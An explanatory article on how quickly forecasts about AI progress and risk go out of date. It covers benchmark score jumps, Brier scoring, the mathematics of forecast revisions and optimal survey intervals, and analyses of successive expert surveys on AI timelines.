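# How often AI risk forecasts need updating, and what infrequent surveys miss

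## What does it mean for a forecast to go out of date?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates, usually probabilities or dates, of what AI systems will be able to do, when, and with what consequences. Some concern one measurable result, such as the best score on a mathematics test by the end of the year. Others concern the arrival of machines that outperform people at every task, or the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Researchers gather most forecasts by elicitation, which means asking people for them in a structured way, and others may quote the answers for years.

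A forecast is a judgement based on what the forecaster knew at the time. It goes out of date when people keep using it after new information has appeared that would change that judgement. How soon this happens depends on the subject. A forecast about AI may be out of date within a year, while a forecast of a country's population in 2040 probably won't be.

### How far two test scores moved in about a year

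The Remote Labor Index measures how much paid freelance work AI can do unaided. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, from architecture to game development, that human professionals had already completed in a median time of 11.5 hours. An AI agent, a system that carries out a long task by itself, receives the same instructions and files as the professional did. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 a new model met it on 41.3%, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, a page about the model by its developer, Anthropic. The other three models with scores on that page met it on between 17.9% and 21.3% of projects, so the new model nearly doubled their best score.

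FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. When it came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, put it at 6.3%, which equals three correct answers on the 48 problems Epoch AI used for scoring. By September 2026, the best score was 97.6%, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model.

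The two FrontierMath scores come from slightly different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 the group corrected 12 of the tier's problems and removed 7, which left 43. A faulty problem can cause a right answer to be marked wrong, so the corrections alone may have raised scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists an earlier change, from November 2025, that gave models ten times as much text to work with on each problem. But the best score had already risen about sixfold before the June corrections. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

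As henry recalls, Epoch AI's page of sample problems once included a remark that AI might not solve some of them for decades. By September 2026, AI models had solved every problem left in the tier at least once.

### Probability forecasts and the Brier score

Nobody can judge a remark like that one right or wrong with any precision, because it leaves open which problems it covers, how many decades it means, and how likely "might" is. A probability forecast removes this ambiguity by assigning a number between 0 and 1 (or 0% and 100%) to an event that will either have happened or not by a fixed date. The forecast question also needs a rule for deciding the answer, and it "resolves" when somebody applies the rule.

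For example, on the day FrontierMath Tier 4 launched, Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, opened a question about the best score by 31 December 2025. At one point traders gave a 50% chance to a final score between 10% and 20%, a 28% chance to one between 20% and 30%, and a 3% chance to anything under 10%. The rules of *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* named Epoch AI's website as the source and counted accuracy on a single attempt. Such detailed rules are useful because published scores can change. In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems and adjusted the scores of several models it had already tested, so a model's score on 31 December could differ from its score a month later.

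Once a question has resolved, the usual way to mark the forecast is the Brier score: the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose that in October 2025, with the best agent at 2.5%, somebody gave a 20% chance that an AI agent would reach 25% on the Remote Labor Index before the end of 2026. The event happened, so the score is

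(0.2 − 1)² = 0.64.

Suppose the same person looked again during 2026, noticed that scores were climbing, and raised the forecast to 70%. The new forecast earns

(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, which is a useful baseline. Some studies also add the squared gap for the opposite outcome. This doubles the scores, to 1.28 and 0.18 here, and changes the scale from 0–1 to 0–2, so anyone comparing scores across studies needs to check which scale each one uses.

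A single Brier score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. An event correctly given a 20% chance will still happen one time in five, and the forecast will then score badly. Researchers therefore average scores over many questions. They can't do this for questions about human extinction or machines that outperform everyone, because those questions have not resolved, and if humans did go extinct, no one would be left to score the forecasts.

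Most published figures are aggregate forecasts, meaning one number made from many people's answers. If five people answer 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 90%, the median (the middle answer) is 20% and the mean is 33%. The median can stay the same even when people's answers change considerably. If the two lowest answers both rise to 18%, the mean rises by about four points but the median is still 20%.

### Ways of asking, and how often each one renews the answer

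In a one-off survey, a group of people answers the questions once, and nobody updates the answers afterwards.

Other surveys ask the same questions again of a fresh sample of people. The largest such survey in this field, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, questioned 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, after an earlier survey of 738 in 2022. Each survey is a round, and the time between rounds is the interval, here about a year. Because the respondents differ from round to round, a shift in the results can come from researchers changing their minds or from differences between the samples.

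A panel avoids that confusion by asking the same people again, which shows each person's revision, the difference between their new and previous answers to the same question. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting contests) every month, but it does not repeat every question monthly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a report from the Forecasting Research Institute, which organises the panel, describes a question about AI's effect on society by 2040 that was asked again after nine months.

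In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities, can change them at any time, and receive scores when the questions resolve. How often forecasts are updated depends on the entrants, since one may revise every morning and another may answer once and never return.

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays one dollar and people will buy and sell it at 30 cents, the price serves as a forecast of roughly 30%. Each trade brings the forecast up to date, but when trading stops, the last price stays on the screen and still looks current.

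### Why a published number may be out of date

Suppose that a year after the 20% forecast of October 2025, a well-informed person would say 70%, but a report still gives a much lower figure. This can happen in three ways, each of which needs a different fix.

The forecast may be out of date because nobody has surveyed the forecasters since. Their 20% may have been a good answer at the time, and they might immediately say 70% if asked again. In that case, the surveys are too far apart, and another round would fix this.

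Alternatively, somebody did ask again, but the forecasters moved only from 20% to 30%. They had the new information and used too little of it. One cause is anchoring, which means staying too close to an earlier answer, one's own or the group's. The update lag is the time between information appearing and the forecast fully reflecting it. Here the news justified a rise of 50 points and the forecasters made a rise of 10, so 80% of the justified change is still missing. Economists who study this in averages of many forecasters call it information rigidity. More frequent rounds help less with this problem than one would hope, because a recent forecast may still not fully reflect the news.

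A forecast can also age between the survey and publication, because analysis, writing and peer review can take months. Readers who go by the publication date will think the forecast is more recent than it is. The relevant date is when people answered. Sandkühler and colleagues give it at the start of their abstract, so readers can see that the results are from no later than October 2023.

A forecast can go out of date even during a short delay before publication. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question was about a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The measure is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. It stood at 1.5 hours when the round opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the round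 still open, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours. Most of the expected rise had therefore happened before the results were published.

Several of these causes can affect the same number. Separating them requires the date people answered, the date of publication, and any earlier answers from the same people. Many citations of AI forecasts give only the year of publication.

### Forecasts that were poor on the day

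A forecast can also be bad from the start. Suppose the evidence available in October 2025 already justified 35%, but the forecaster said 20% because of carelessness, a misreading of the question, or a general habit of expecting too little. If a well-informed person would say 70% a year later, the gap is 50 points. Fifteen of those points come from the original error, and the other 35 come from the forecast going out of date.

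The split matters because the two parts of the error need different remedies. New information gives people a reason to correct the 35 points, but it doesn't make them more careful, so surveying the same people again may well reproduce the other 15. Reducing those would take different people, clearer questions or better training.

We can choose the 35% in a made-up example, but nobody recorded what an ideally informed person would actually have said in October 2025, and hindsight makes almost any outcome look foreseeable. The best available substitute is other forecasts from the same time, compared over many questions because a single outcome can't show why a forecast was wrong. If other people with access to the same facts did clearly better, the forecast was probably poor from the start. If everyone was about equally wrong, and everyone improved once certain news came out, it more likely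 went out of date.

### Progress that forecasters already expected

A forecast goes out of date when what has happened so far differs from what the forecaster expected to have happened by then. A year of rapid AI progress does not necessarily make a forecast stale, because the forecast may already account for that progress. If a forecaster expected a score to triple by December and it does, they have learned little that would change the forecast.

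A forecast can go out of date even when nothing happens. Suppose an event has a 40% chance of happening in the next twelve months, with the risk spread evenly over the year. The chance of getting through six months without the event is the square root of 0.6, or about 77%. If the first six months pass without it, the chance that it happens before the original deadline is therefore about 23%, and the 40% forecast is out of date.

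The figure in the METR question rose much faster than the panel's experts forecast, even though they expected fast progress. They expected it to go from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December, more than doubling in about eight months. On a smooth path at that rate, it would have been about 1.6 hours on 8 May, but it was 3.1. This was a strong reason to revise the forecast, because a doubling the experts had expected to take months happened within three weeks.

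How much the May result should change a forecast depends on how the expert expected scores to rise. AI scores tend to jump when a company releases a model and then stay flat for a while. An expert who had expected one big jump at some point in 2026 could reasonably treat the May result as that jump and stay close to 3.4 hours. One who had expected several smaller steps should have gone well above that. Their original end-of-year forecasts would look the same, so a reader would need their reasons, or their forecasts for dates in between, to know which of them had fallen behind.

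## How much accuracy does a forecast lose as it ages, and when does renewing it pay?

An organisation deciding whether to pay for another round of forecasting needs some idea of how much accuracy the old forecast has lost. It can estimate this roughly before seeing the new forecast, because the loss depends only on how far a good forecast tends to move.

### Why good revisions average zero

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as her probabilities imply, so that about 20% of the events she gives a 20% chance come true. Suppose she says 20% today but expects that next month she will, on average, be saying 30%. Then she already believes that the evidence on its way favours 30%, and she should say 30% now. Once she has made every correction of this kind, her expected revision is zero:

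E[pt] = p0

Here p0 is today's forecast, pt is her forecast of the same event at a later time t, and E[…] is the average over everything that might happen in between.

A sequence of forecasts is a martingale if the expected value of the next forecast, given what is known now, equals the current one. In *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) prove that a sequence of forecasts for one event is calibrated exactly when the forecasts, with the outcome added at the end, form a martingale. Their definition requires each forecast to use at least the information behind the earlier ones. They build on work by the economist William Nordhaus, who showed that efficient revisions to forecasts of a quantity average zero and are uncorrelated. If an efficient forecaster raises her estimate in March, that is no reason to expect another rise in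 April.

Revisions can average zero and still usually go the same way. In the earlier example of an event with a 40% chance of happening within a year, the forecast falls to 22.5% if six months pass quietly, which has probability 0.775, and otherwise jumps to 100%. The average is

0.775 × 0.225 + 0.225 × 1 ≈ 0.40,

so the expected revision is zero, although the forecaster will probably revise downwards. A forecast that drifts steadily in one direction is therefore weak evidence of bad updating.

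### The accuracy lost by keeping an old forecast

Let Y be the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The error of the old forecast splits into the part that an update would have removed and the part that would have remained:

p0 − Y = (p0 − pt) + (pt − Y)

Squaring both sides gives

(p0 − Y)² = (p0 − pt)² + 2(p0 − pt)(pt − Y) + (pt − Y)².

Now take the average of each term. At time t both forecasts are known numbers, and because pt is calibrated on everything known by then, Y averages pt. The factor (pt − Y) therefore averages zero and the middle term disappears. Rearranging what is left gives

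E[(p0 − Y)²] − E[(pt − Y)²] = E[(pt − p0)²].

The left-hand side is the difference between two expected Brier scores, which is the accuracy lost by keeping the old forecast. The right-hand side is the expected squared revision. It does not include the outcome, so the loss can be estimated even for a question that will not resolve for decades, provided there are well-calibrated forecasters whose revisions can stand in for pt.

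For example, suppose a forecast stands at 20%, and news due next month will raise it to 50% with probability 1/4 or lower it to 10% with probability 3/4. The average of the new forecasts is still 20%. A calibrated forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), so keeping the old forecast gives

0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16,

while renewing it gives

1/4 × (0.5 × 0.5) + 3/4 × (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.0625 + 0.0675 = 0.13.

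Using the old forecast instead of updating it raises the expected squared error by 0.03. Averaging the squared revisions also gives this figure: 1/4 × 0.3² + 3/4 × 0.1² = 0.0225 + 0.0075 = 0.03. Three quarters of the increase comes from the less likely case, because a revision three times as large adds nine times as much squared error.

A calibration check would miss this loss. If somebody gave 20% on a hundred such questions and never updated, about 20 of the events would still happen. *Calibeating* (2022) splits the Brier score into a calibration part and a refinement part, which depends on how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. The stale forecaster gives 20% both to 25 questions that should now be at 50% and to 75 that should be at 10%, which hurts refinement but leaves calibration intact.

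The derivation uses the calibration of the new forecast only, so it also covers an old forecast that was poor on the day. In the earlier example, the evidence justified 35% and the forecaster said 20%. Revisions from 35% average zero, so the expected squared gap between her 20% and a later good forecast is

E[(pt − 0.35)²] + (0.35 − 0.20)².

The first term starts at zero and grows as news arrives. The second, which comes from the forecast's original mistake, stays at 0.0225, so it may well be the larger of the two early on.

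### How far a forecast should move in total

A natural measure of the uncertainty in a probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) compares this with movement, the sum of the squared revisions. For anyone who updates correctly, expected movement between any two dates equals the expected fall in uncertainty over the same period.

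Their proof takes a few lines. Over a single step from pt to pt+1, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(pt+1 − pt)² − [pt(1 − pt) − pt+1(1 − pt+1)] = (2pt − 1)(pt − pt+1).

At time t the first factor on the right is already known, and the second averages zero because the expected revision is zero. The expected difference is therefore zero for each step, and so is its sum over any number of steps.

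Because no uncertainty is left when a question resolves, a forecast's expected total movement, measured as the sum of its squared changes, must equal p0(1 − p0), where p0 is the starting forecast. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with a person who watches two coin tosses and forecasts the chance of two heads, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is a tail, the forecast drops to 0% and total movement is 1/16. If it is a head, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

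A forecast therefore has a fixed amount of expected movement ahead of it. For a 20% forecast, that amount is 0.16, whether the news comes quickly or over thirty years. Expected losses add up across months because revisions are uncorrelated, so the expected loss after two months is the first month's expected squared revision plus the second's.

Augenblick and Rabin use the equality to test how people react to news. They divide total movement by the total fall in uncertainty over many questions. Someone who updates correctly should score about 1. A higher ratio suggests that people overreact to new evidence or neglect what they knew before, and a lower one suggests that they underreact or cling to their first impression. The test doesn't require knowing what the news was or what the right forecast would have been.

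Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who made about 593,000 forecasts on 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The ratio was 1.20, so the forecasts moved 20% too much. Random noise in the answers also adds movement, but they calculated that it would have to be implausibly large to explain the result. On Betfair, a British betting exchange, the ratio for odds during sports matches was 1.046, or 1.012 without the smallest trades. An algorithm that estimates the chance of winning during baseball games had a ratio of 0.931, so its estimates moved slightly too little.

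The test is poor at finding people who update late, because the equality also holds when beliefs are observed at only some dates or when a person never sees some of the news. Somebody who ignores a question for six months and then adjusts by exactly the right amount will pass. An organiser who sees a ratio of 1.20 can therefore conclude that forecasters changed their answers too much when they did change them, but not that they looked at the question often enough.

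### The best interval between rounds

To choose an interval, an organiser has to put the cost of a round and the cost of ageing in the same units. Let c be the cost of a round and T the number of months between rounds. Suppose a forecast that is a months old costs its users k × a dollars a month through worse decisions. Over one interval this adds up to the area of a triangle with base T and height kT, which is kT²/2. Dividing everything by T gives the cost per month:

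C(T) = c/T + kT/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the minimum:

−c/T² + k/2 = 0, so T = √(2c/k).

The assumption that losses grow in a straight line holds if revisions are uncorrelated and every month is expected to bring the same amount of news, because the revisions then add up at a steady rate. Engineers use the same rule for sensors. *Sampling of the Wiener Process for Remote Estimation over a Channel* (Sun, Polyanskiy and Uysal-Biyikoglu, 2017) studies a quantity that wanders at random and a distant observer who has only the latest reading. If the reading times don't depend on the quantity, the observer's expected squared error equals the age of the reading, in suitable units.

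Suppose that being 10 percentage points away from the current best forecast costs a government office $20,000 a month, and that this cost rises with the square of the gap. Suppose also that the expected squared revision is 0.002 a month, which corresponds to typical monthly revisions of four or five points. A gap of 10 points has a square of 0.01, so each month of age adds 0.002/0.01 × $20,000 = $4,000 to the monthly cost. That is k. If a round costs $50,000, the best interval is

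T = √(2 × 50,000 / 4,000) = √25 = 5 months.

Now suppose news arrives four times as fast, meaning that the expected squared revision each month is four times as large. Then k is $16,000 and the best interval is √6.25, or two and a half months, so quadrupling the rate of news only doubles how often surveys should be run.

| Interval | Cost of rounds per month | Cost of ageing per month | Total | Total with news four times as fast |
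|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $50,000 | $2,000 | $52,000 | $58,000 |
| 2.5 months | $20,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 | $40,000 |
| 5 months | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| 12 months | $4,200 | $24,000 | $28,200 | $100,200 |

An interval half or twice the ideal length raises the total cost by only 25%, so an organiser who gets k wrong by a factor of four still ends up fairly close to the minimum. But larger mistakes are expensive. With the faster news, an annual survey costs two and a half times as much as the best schedule.

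*Inattentive Producers* (Reis, 2006) models a similar choice for a business that sets prices. Because acquiring, absorbing and processing information are all costly, it is rational for the business to ignore news between occasional updates. Forecasts also have absorbing and processing costs. If officials need two weeks to work out what a new forecast means for them, c should include the cost of that time as well as the cost of the survey, which makes the best interval between updates longer.

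When people update their forecasts on different days, their average forecast moves gradually after a piece of news, even if each person adjusts fully when they update. Using this model, *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2010) estimates that professional forecasters of US inflation go an average of six to seven months between updates.

### A delay before publication

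The calculation so far assumes that users get the forecast on the day people answer. If publication takes d months, the forecast is already d months old when it comes into use, and d + T months old when the next one replaces it. Its average age is d + T/2, so the cost per month becomes

C(T) = c/T + kT/2 + kd.

The new term, kd, doesn't contain T, so the best interval stays the same and more frequent rounds don't reduce the extra loss. With a delay of three months, kd is $12,000 a month in the original example. With the faster news it is $48,000 a month, more than the $40,000 a month that the rounds and the ageing between rounds cost together on the best schedule. Cutting the delay from three months to one would then save $32,000 a month. An organisation in that position should probably speed up its analysis before it pays for more surveys.

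More frequent rounds can even lengthen the delay. In the sensor model, Sun and colleagues prove that taking a new reading while the last one is still on its way is a mistake, since the new one would have to wait in a queue. A small survey team that can analyse only one round at a time has much the same problem.

### When news comes in bursts

People disagree about how evenly news arrives for forecasts of AI catastrophe. Kwa, in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, imagines a probability that starts at 50% and moves one point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%. Expected movement is 0.25 and each step contributes 0.01² = 0.0001, so the forecaster should expect 2,500 steps, or four or five a week if they are spread over ten years. Starting from 20%, the forecaster should expect 1,600 steps.

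A commenter replied with a case in which almost nothing happens for years. Suppose the 50% comes from a catastrophe that is equally likely to strike at any time in the next ten years and gives no warning. The forecast then falls by roughly a tenth of a percentage point in a typical week, and there is an even chance that it never makes a large move. Expected movement is still 0.25, but nearly all of it comes from one possible jump. Kwa and the commenter agreed that both patterns are mathematically possible. Kwa thinks evidence about AI mostly allows many small updates, which seems reasonable for someone who follows the field closely.

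The formula still holds when large pieces of news arrive at unpredictable times but at a steady average rate, because the expected squared revision still grows in proportion to age. Five months therefore remains the best fixed interval in the example, though a fixed interval may no longer be the best schedule.

Suppose the forecast moves only in response to major model releases, which happen twice a year at unpredictable times. Running a round straight after each release costs $100,000 a year, or about $8,300 a month, and keeps the forecast close to current. The five-month schedule costs $20,000 a month. But the saving depends on recognising which releases matter. If the organisers treat some release every month as important, they spend $50,000 a month and would have done better with a fixed schedule.

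Tests of this idea on statistical models have given mixed results. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (Katz, 2026) simulated prediction models in a changing environment and compared retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining whenever a model had drifted too far from a continuously updated copy. Across 72 combinations of costs and types of change, the drift trigger always beat the best fixed schedule, with a total cost about 32% lower on average. When nothing changed, the schedule led to about 47 retrainings and the trigger to between one and two.

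Deciding when to trigger an update is easy in the simulation, because a continuously updated copy of the forecast is always available for comparison. A human panel that was always up to date would make the survey unnecessary, so organisers have to rely on a signal that is easier to collect, such as a benchmark score, which may move when the forecast shouldn't.

Triggers for renewing a forecast helped less on real data than in the simulation. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (Katz, 2026) compares ways of deciding when to choose a new type of model, using 47,982 monthly series from a forecasting competition. A trigger based on the model's recent errors did no better than a fixed schedule with the same number of renewals. A more elaborate trigger beat the schedule by 0.4% on forecasts eighteen months ahead. The type of model made little difference to accuracy in these series,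 so better timing could improve it only slightly. Forecasts that jump when a company releases an AI model probably behave more like the simulated data, but neither study used human judgements about AI.

### Small probabilities and the price of an error

A straight line can't continue forever, because a probability must stay between 0 and 1. A 20% forecast has 0.16 of expected movement in total, which would last 80 months at 0.002 a month, so the straight line is a fair approximation over five months. A 1% forecast has only 0.0099, which would run out in about five months at the same rate. Forecasts near 0% or 100% must therefore move much more slowly on average, unless their questions resolve soon.

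The same limit applies to forecasts about distant dates. Suppose somebody gives an event a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2050, about 288 months away. If news arrives evenly, the expected squared revision is 0.16/288, or about 0.00056 a month. With the same costs as before, k falls to about $1,100 and the best interval between updates is nine and a half months. If most of the relevant news comes in the next few years, the interval should be shorter now and longer later.

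The $20,000 is the hardest number to justify, and Katz's simulation shows how much can depend on such a choice. When Katz used a different unit that made retraining much cheaper, the trigger beat the calendar in 48 of the 72 cases instead of all of them. The squared gap may also be the wrong measure of harm. A revision from 1% to 3% has the same squared size as one from 50% to 52%. But if the event is human extinction, the first revision triples the expected harm, and most people deciding how much to spend on prevention would care about it far more than the second.

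For a single yes-or-no decision, the value of a new round can be calculated directly. In the earlier example, a 20% forecast will become either 50% or 10%. Suppose a precaution costs $4 million and prevents a $10 million loss if the event happens. It is worth taking when the probability is above 40%, so at 20% the office does nothing. If a new round gives 50%, the office pays $4 million to avoid an expected loss of $5 million, a gain of $1 million. This happens a quarter of the time, so the round is worth $250,000, five times what it costs. If the precaution costs $6 million, it is worth taking only above 60%. Neither 50% nor 10% would then change the office's decision, so the round is worth nothing, even though the old forecast loses as much accuracy as before.

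## What did surveys of AI researchers miss between rounds?

Some of the most widely quoted forecasts of advanced AI come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that she had run it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The date by which researchers saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task barely moved in the six years between the first two surveys, then moved thirteen years in the roughly fourteen months between the second and third.

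### The respondents and the two main questions

AI Impacts invites people who published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals in the previous year. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it wrote to 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and offered $50 for taking part. The response rate was 15%, compared with 17% in 2022. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to accept.

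Each person answers a random selection of the questions. Some estimate when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the organisers call high-level machine intelligence. A smaller group estimates when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions are about what will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Sandkühler and colleagues give these results:

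| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on all tasks | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| 10% chance, all tasks | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance, all tasks | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Answers on all occupations | 97 | 202 | 774 |
| 10% chance, all occupations | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance, all occupations | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

People usually quote the one-year change between 2016 and 2022, which makes opinion look steadier than it was. Over those six years, the 10% date for all tasks moved four years later, and the 50% date for all occupations moved 26 years later. All four dates then moved earlier in 2023, but the two 10% dates were still later than in 2016.

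### How three answers become one date

Half the respondents give a probability for each of three future years, which are 10, 20 and 40 years away for the all-tasks question. The other half say how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Either way, each person gives three points on a curve that shows the probability rising over time.

Sandkühler and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each person's points. The curve has two adjustable numbers, starts at zero on the day of the survey and rises towards 100%. They then average everyone's curves in each future year and publish the year in which the average reaches 50%. If three people's curves stood at 90%, 50% and 10% in 2047, the published date would be 2047, even though two of the three people strongly disagree with it.

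A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points, so some answers get distorted. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers with more flexible curves, which changed little. Other choices mattered far more. When he pooled the tasks and occupations questions and used the median instead of the mean, the 50% date became 2073. He had very little confidence that the median was the better choice and only moderate confidence in the pooling. Still, two reasonable ways of analysing the same answers gave dates 26 years apart, twice the change between rounds.

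### Thirteen years in fourteen months

Sandkühler and colleagues list several events that happened between the two rounds: the launches of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first two versions of Claude, two widely signed open letters about AI safety, and the first moves towards regulation in several countries. Any of these could have changed researchers' minds, but the survey can't separate their effects because no round took place between them.

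The two rounds also can't show when opinion changed between them, which matters for anyone who relied on the 2060 date in the meantime. If opinion moved evenly, that date was off by an average of six and a half years, and a round every seven months would have halved the error. If everyone changed their minds when ChatGPT appeared, about four months after the 2022 round closed, the date matched opinion for four months and was off by thirteen years for the next ten months. In that case, one extra round in December 2022 would have removed nearly all of the error.

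Researchers may also have overreacted. Their average could have dropped to 2040 in the spring of 2023 and been rising again by October, or it could still have been falling. Metaculus, a forecasting website whose users can revise their answers at any time, shows how much forecasts can change between annual surveys. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gives its median date for the first general AI system as 2055 in January 2022 and 2033 in June 2025. But Sandkühler and colleagues found a date of 2031 in January 2025, so the forecast moved two years later in five months. Surveys taken every January would not have caught this small reversal until the following year. Metaculus asks a different group about a different event, so its dates do not correct the researchers' dates.

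The apparent stability before 2022 is also uncertain, because forecasts could have swung widely in either direction between two similar survey results six years apart. One outside survey makes that a little less likely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a late 2019 survey that asked AI researchers about machines that can do every or almost every human task. The researchers gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2060, according to *Futures with Digital Minds*.

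### Changed minds or different people

The 2022 round went to a random half of the researchers who had published at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, the previous year. The 2023 round went to everyone the organisers could reach from six venues. If researchers at the four new venues expected faster progress, the forecast date could have moved earlier without anyone changing their mind.

Sandkühler and colleagues compared the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at one of the original two conferences with everyone else. The two groups' 50% dates for all tasks differed by only a quarter of a year. Their dates for all occupations differed by 6.3 years, which is still small compared with the 48-year change in that forecast. The new venues therefore explain almost none of the move from 2060 to 2047 in the forecast for all tasks.

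The mix of countries can't explain all of it either. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years sooner than the rest did. A larger share of these respondents would bring the date forward, but only by about 11 years even if their share rose from zero to 100%.

Chance also looks like a poor explanation. Among people who gave years for fixed probabilities, the average wait until a 50% chance was 12.5 years shorter, excluding the most extreme answers, with a confidence interval from about 8 to 17 years.

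Opinion in the field probably changed, but that could mean that most researchers changed their forecasts slightly, that a minority changed theirs by several decades, or that newcomers who first published in 2022 replaced people with longer timelines. The completion rate also rose, from 73% in 2022 to 95% in 2023. Surveying the same people in each round would settle much of this. Zhang and colleagues resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016, which is rare in surveys of this kind, though panels do it routinely.

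### Wording moved the date further than a year of news

In the 2023 survey, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put a 50% chance of AI doing all tasks 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. The organisers had assigned the two versions of the question at random, so the 17-year gap comes from the wording. That gap is larger than the 13-year change between rounds.

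The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still, at 69 years. It is also hard to defend, because a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than a person should be able to do every job. Sandkühler and colleagues don't know the cause. They point out that only the tasks question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that the occupations question follows several others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Adamczewski found that the tasks result has been reported far more widely than the occupations result, so people who follow the news rarely see the contradiction.

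Wording alone doesn't explain the change between rounds. Both rounds used the same wordings, so any bias from them should affect both dates in much the same way and mostly cancel out when the two are compared. Even the wording that produced the longer forecast in 2023 gave 34 years, which was shorter than the combined 2022 result of 37 years.

The surveys are therefore much better at showing whether researchers' expectations have changed than at giving a date. A government can learn from two rounds whether researchers now expect advanced AI sooner, but asking the same questions every month would not help it decide whether to prepare for 2040 or 2057, because the 17-year gap would remain.

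### Forecasts for narrower tasks

The 2023 round also covered 39 narrower tasks, with about 250 estimates for each. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could make an AI do it within a year if it chose to. Of the 32 tasks carried over from 2022, 21 were expected earlier than before and 11 later, with an average shift of one year earlier. In one of the clearest shifts, the forecast for writing a novel or story good enough for the New York Times best-seller list moved from about 2038 to about 2030, as The Decoder reported.

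Changes in the forecasts for individual tasks should be read with some caution. Sandkühler and colleagues tested the change for each of the 32 tasks, using only respondents who had given years for fixed probabilities. Seven changes were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, where one or two would be expected by chance.

Some tasks in the 2023 survey were arguably feasible before anyone answered it. The organisers kept every task from the 2016 survey, whether or not they thought AI could already do it. Respondents expected AI to write simple Python code for algorithms like quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list, sooner than it would do any other task. ChatGPT had been public for almost a year by then, and people were already using it to write such code.

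The respondents may have known this. The question describes a system that receives only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work. A careful reader could decide that a model trained on thousands of published quicksort programs doesn't qualify. That distinction made more sense in 2016 than in 2023. Fixed wording lets researchers compare rounds, but the question can go out of date.

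The two 50% dates furthest in the future were both for mathematics. In October 2023 the 50% date was 22 years away for proving theorems that top journals would publish, and 27 years away, in 2050, for solving a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. By September 2026 AI models had solved every problem left in FrontierMath Tier 4, the test of research-level mathematics. This suggests that both dates may be too late, although the test problems already had known answers, so solving them is not the same as proving a new theorem.

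If researchers' forecasts about mathematics are wrong, more frequent surveys around 2023 would probably not have corrected them. The theorem question was in both rounds, and the estimated change between them was less than a tenth of a year, with a confidence interval of about seven years in each direction. There is no sign that ChatGPT and GPT-4 made researchers expect publishable theorems sooner. Experts still disagreed widely about the prize problems two years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%.

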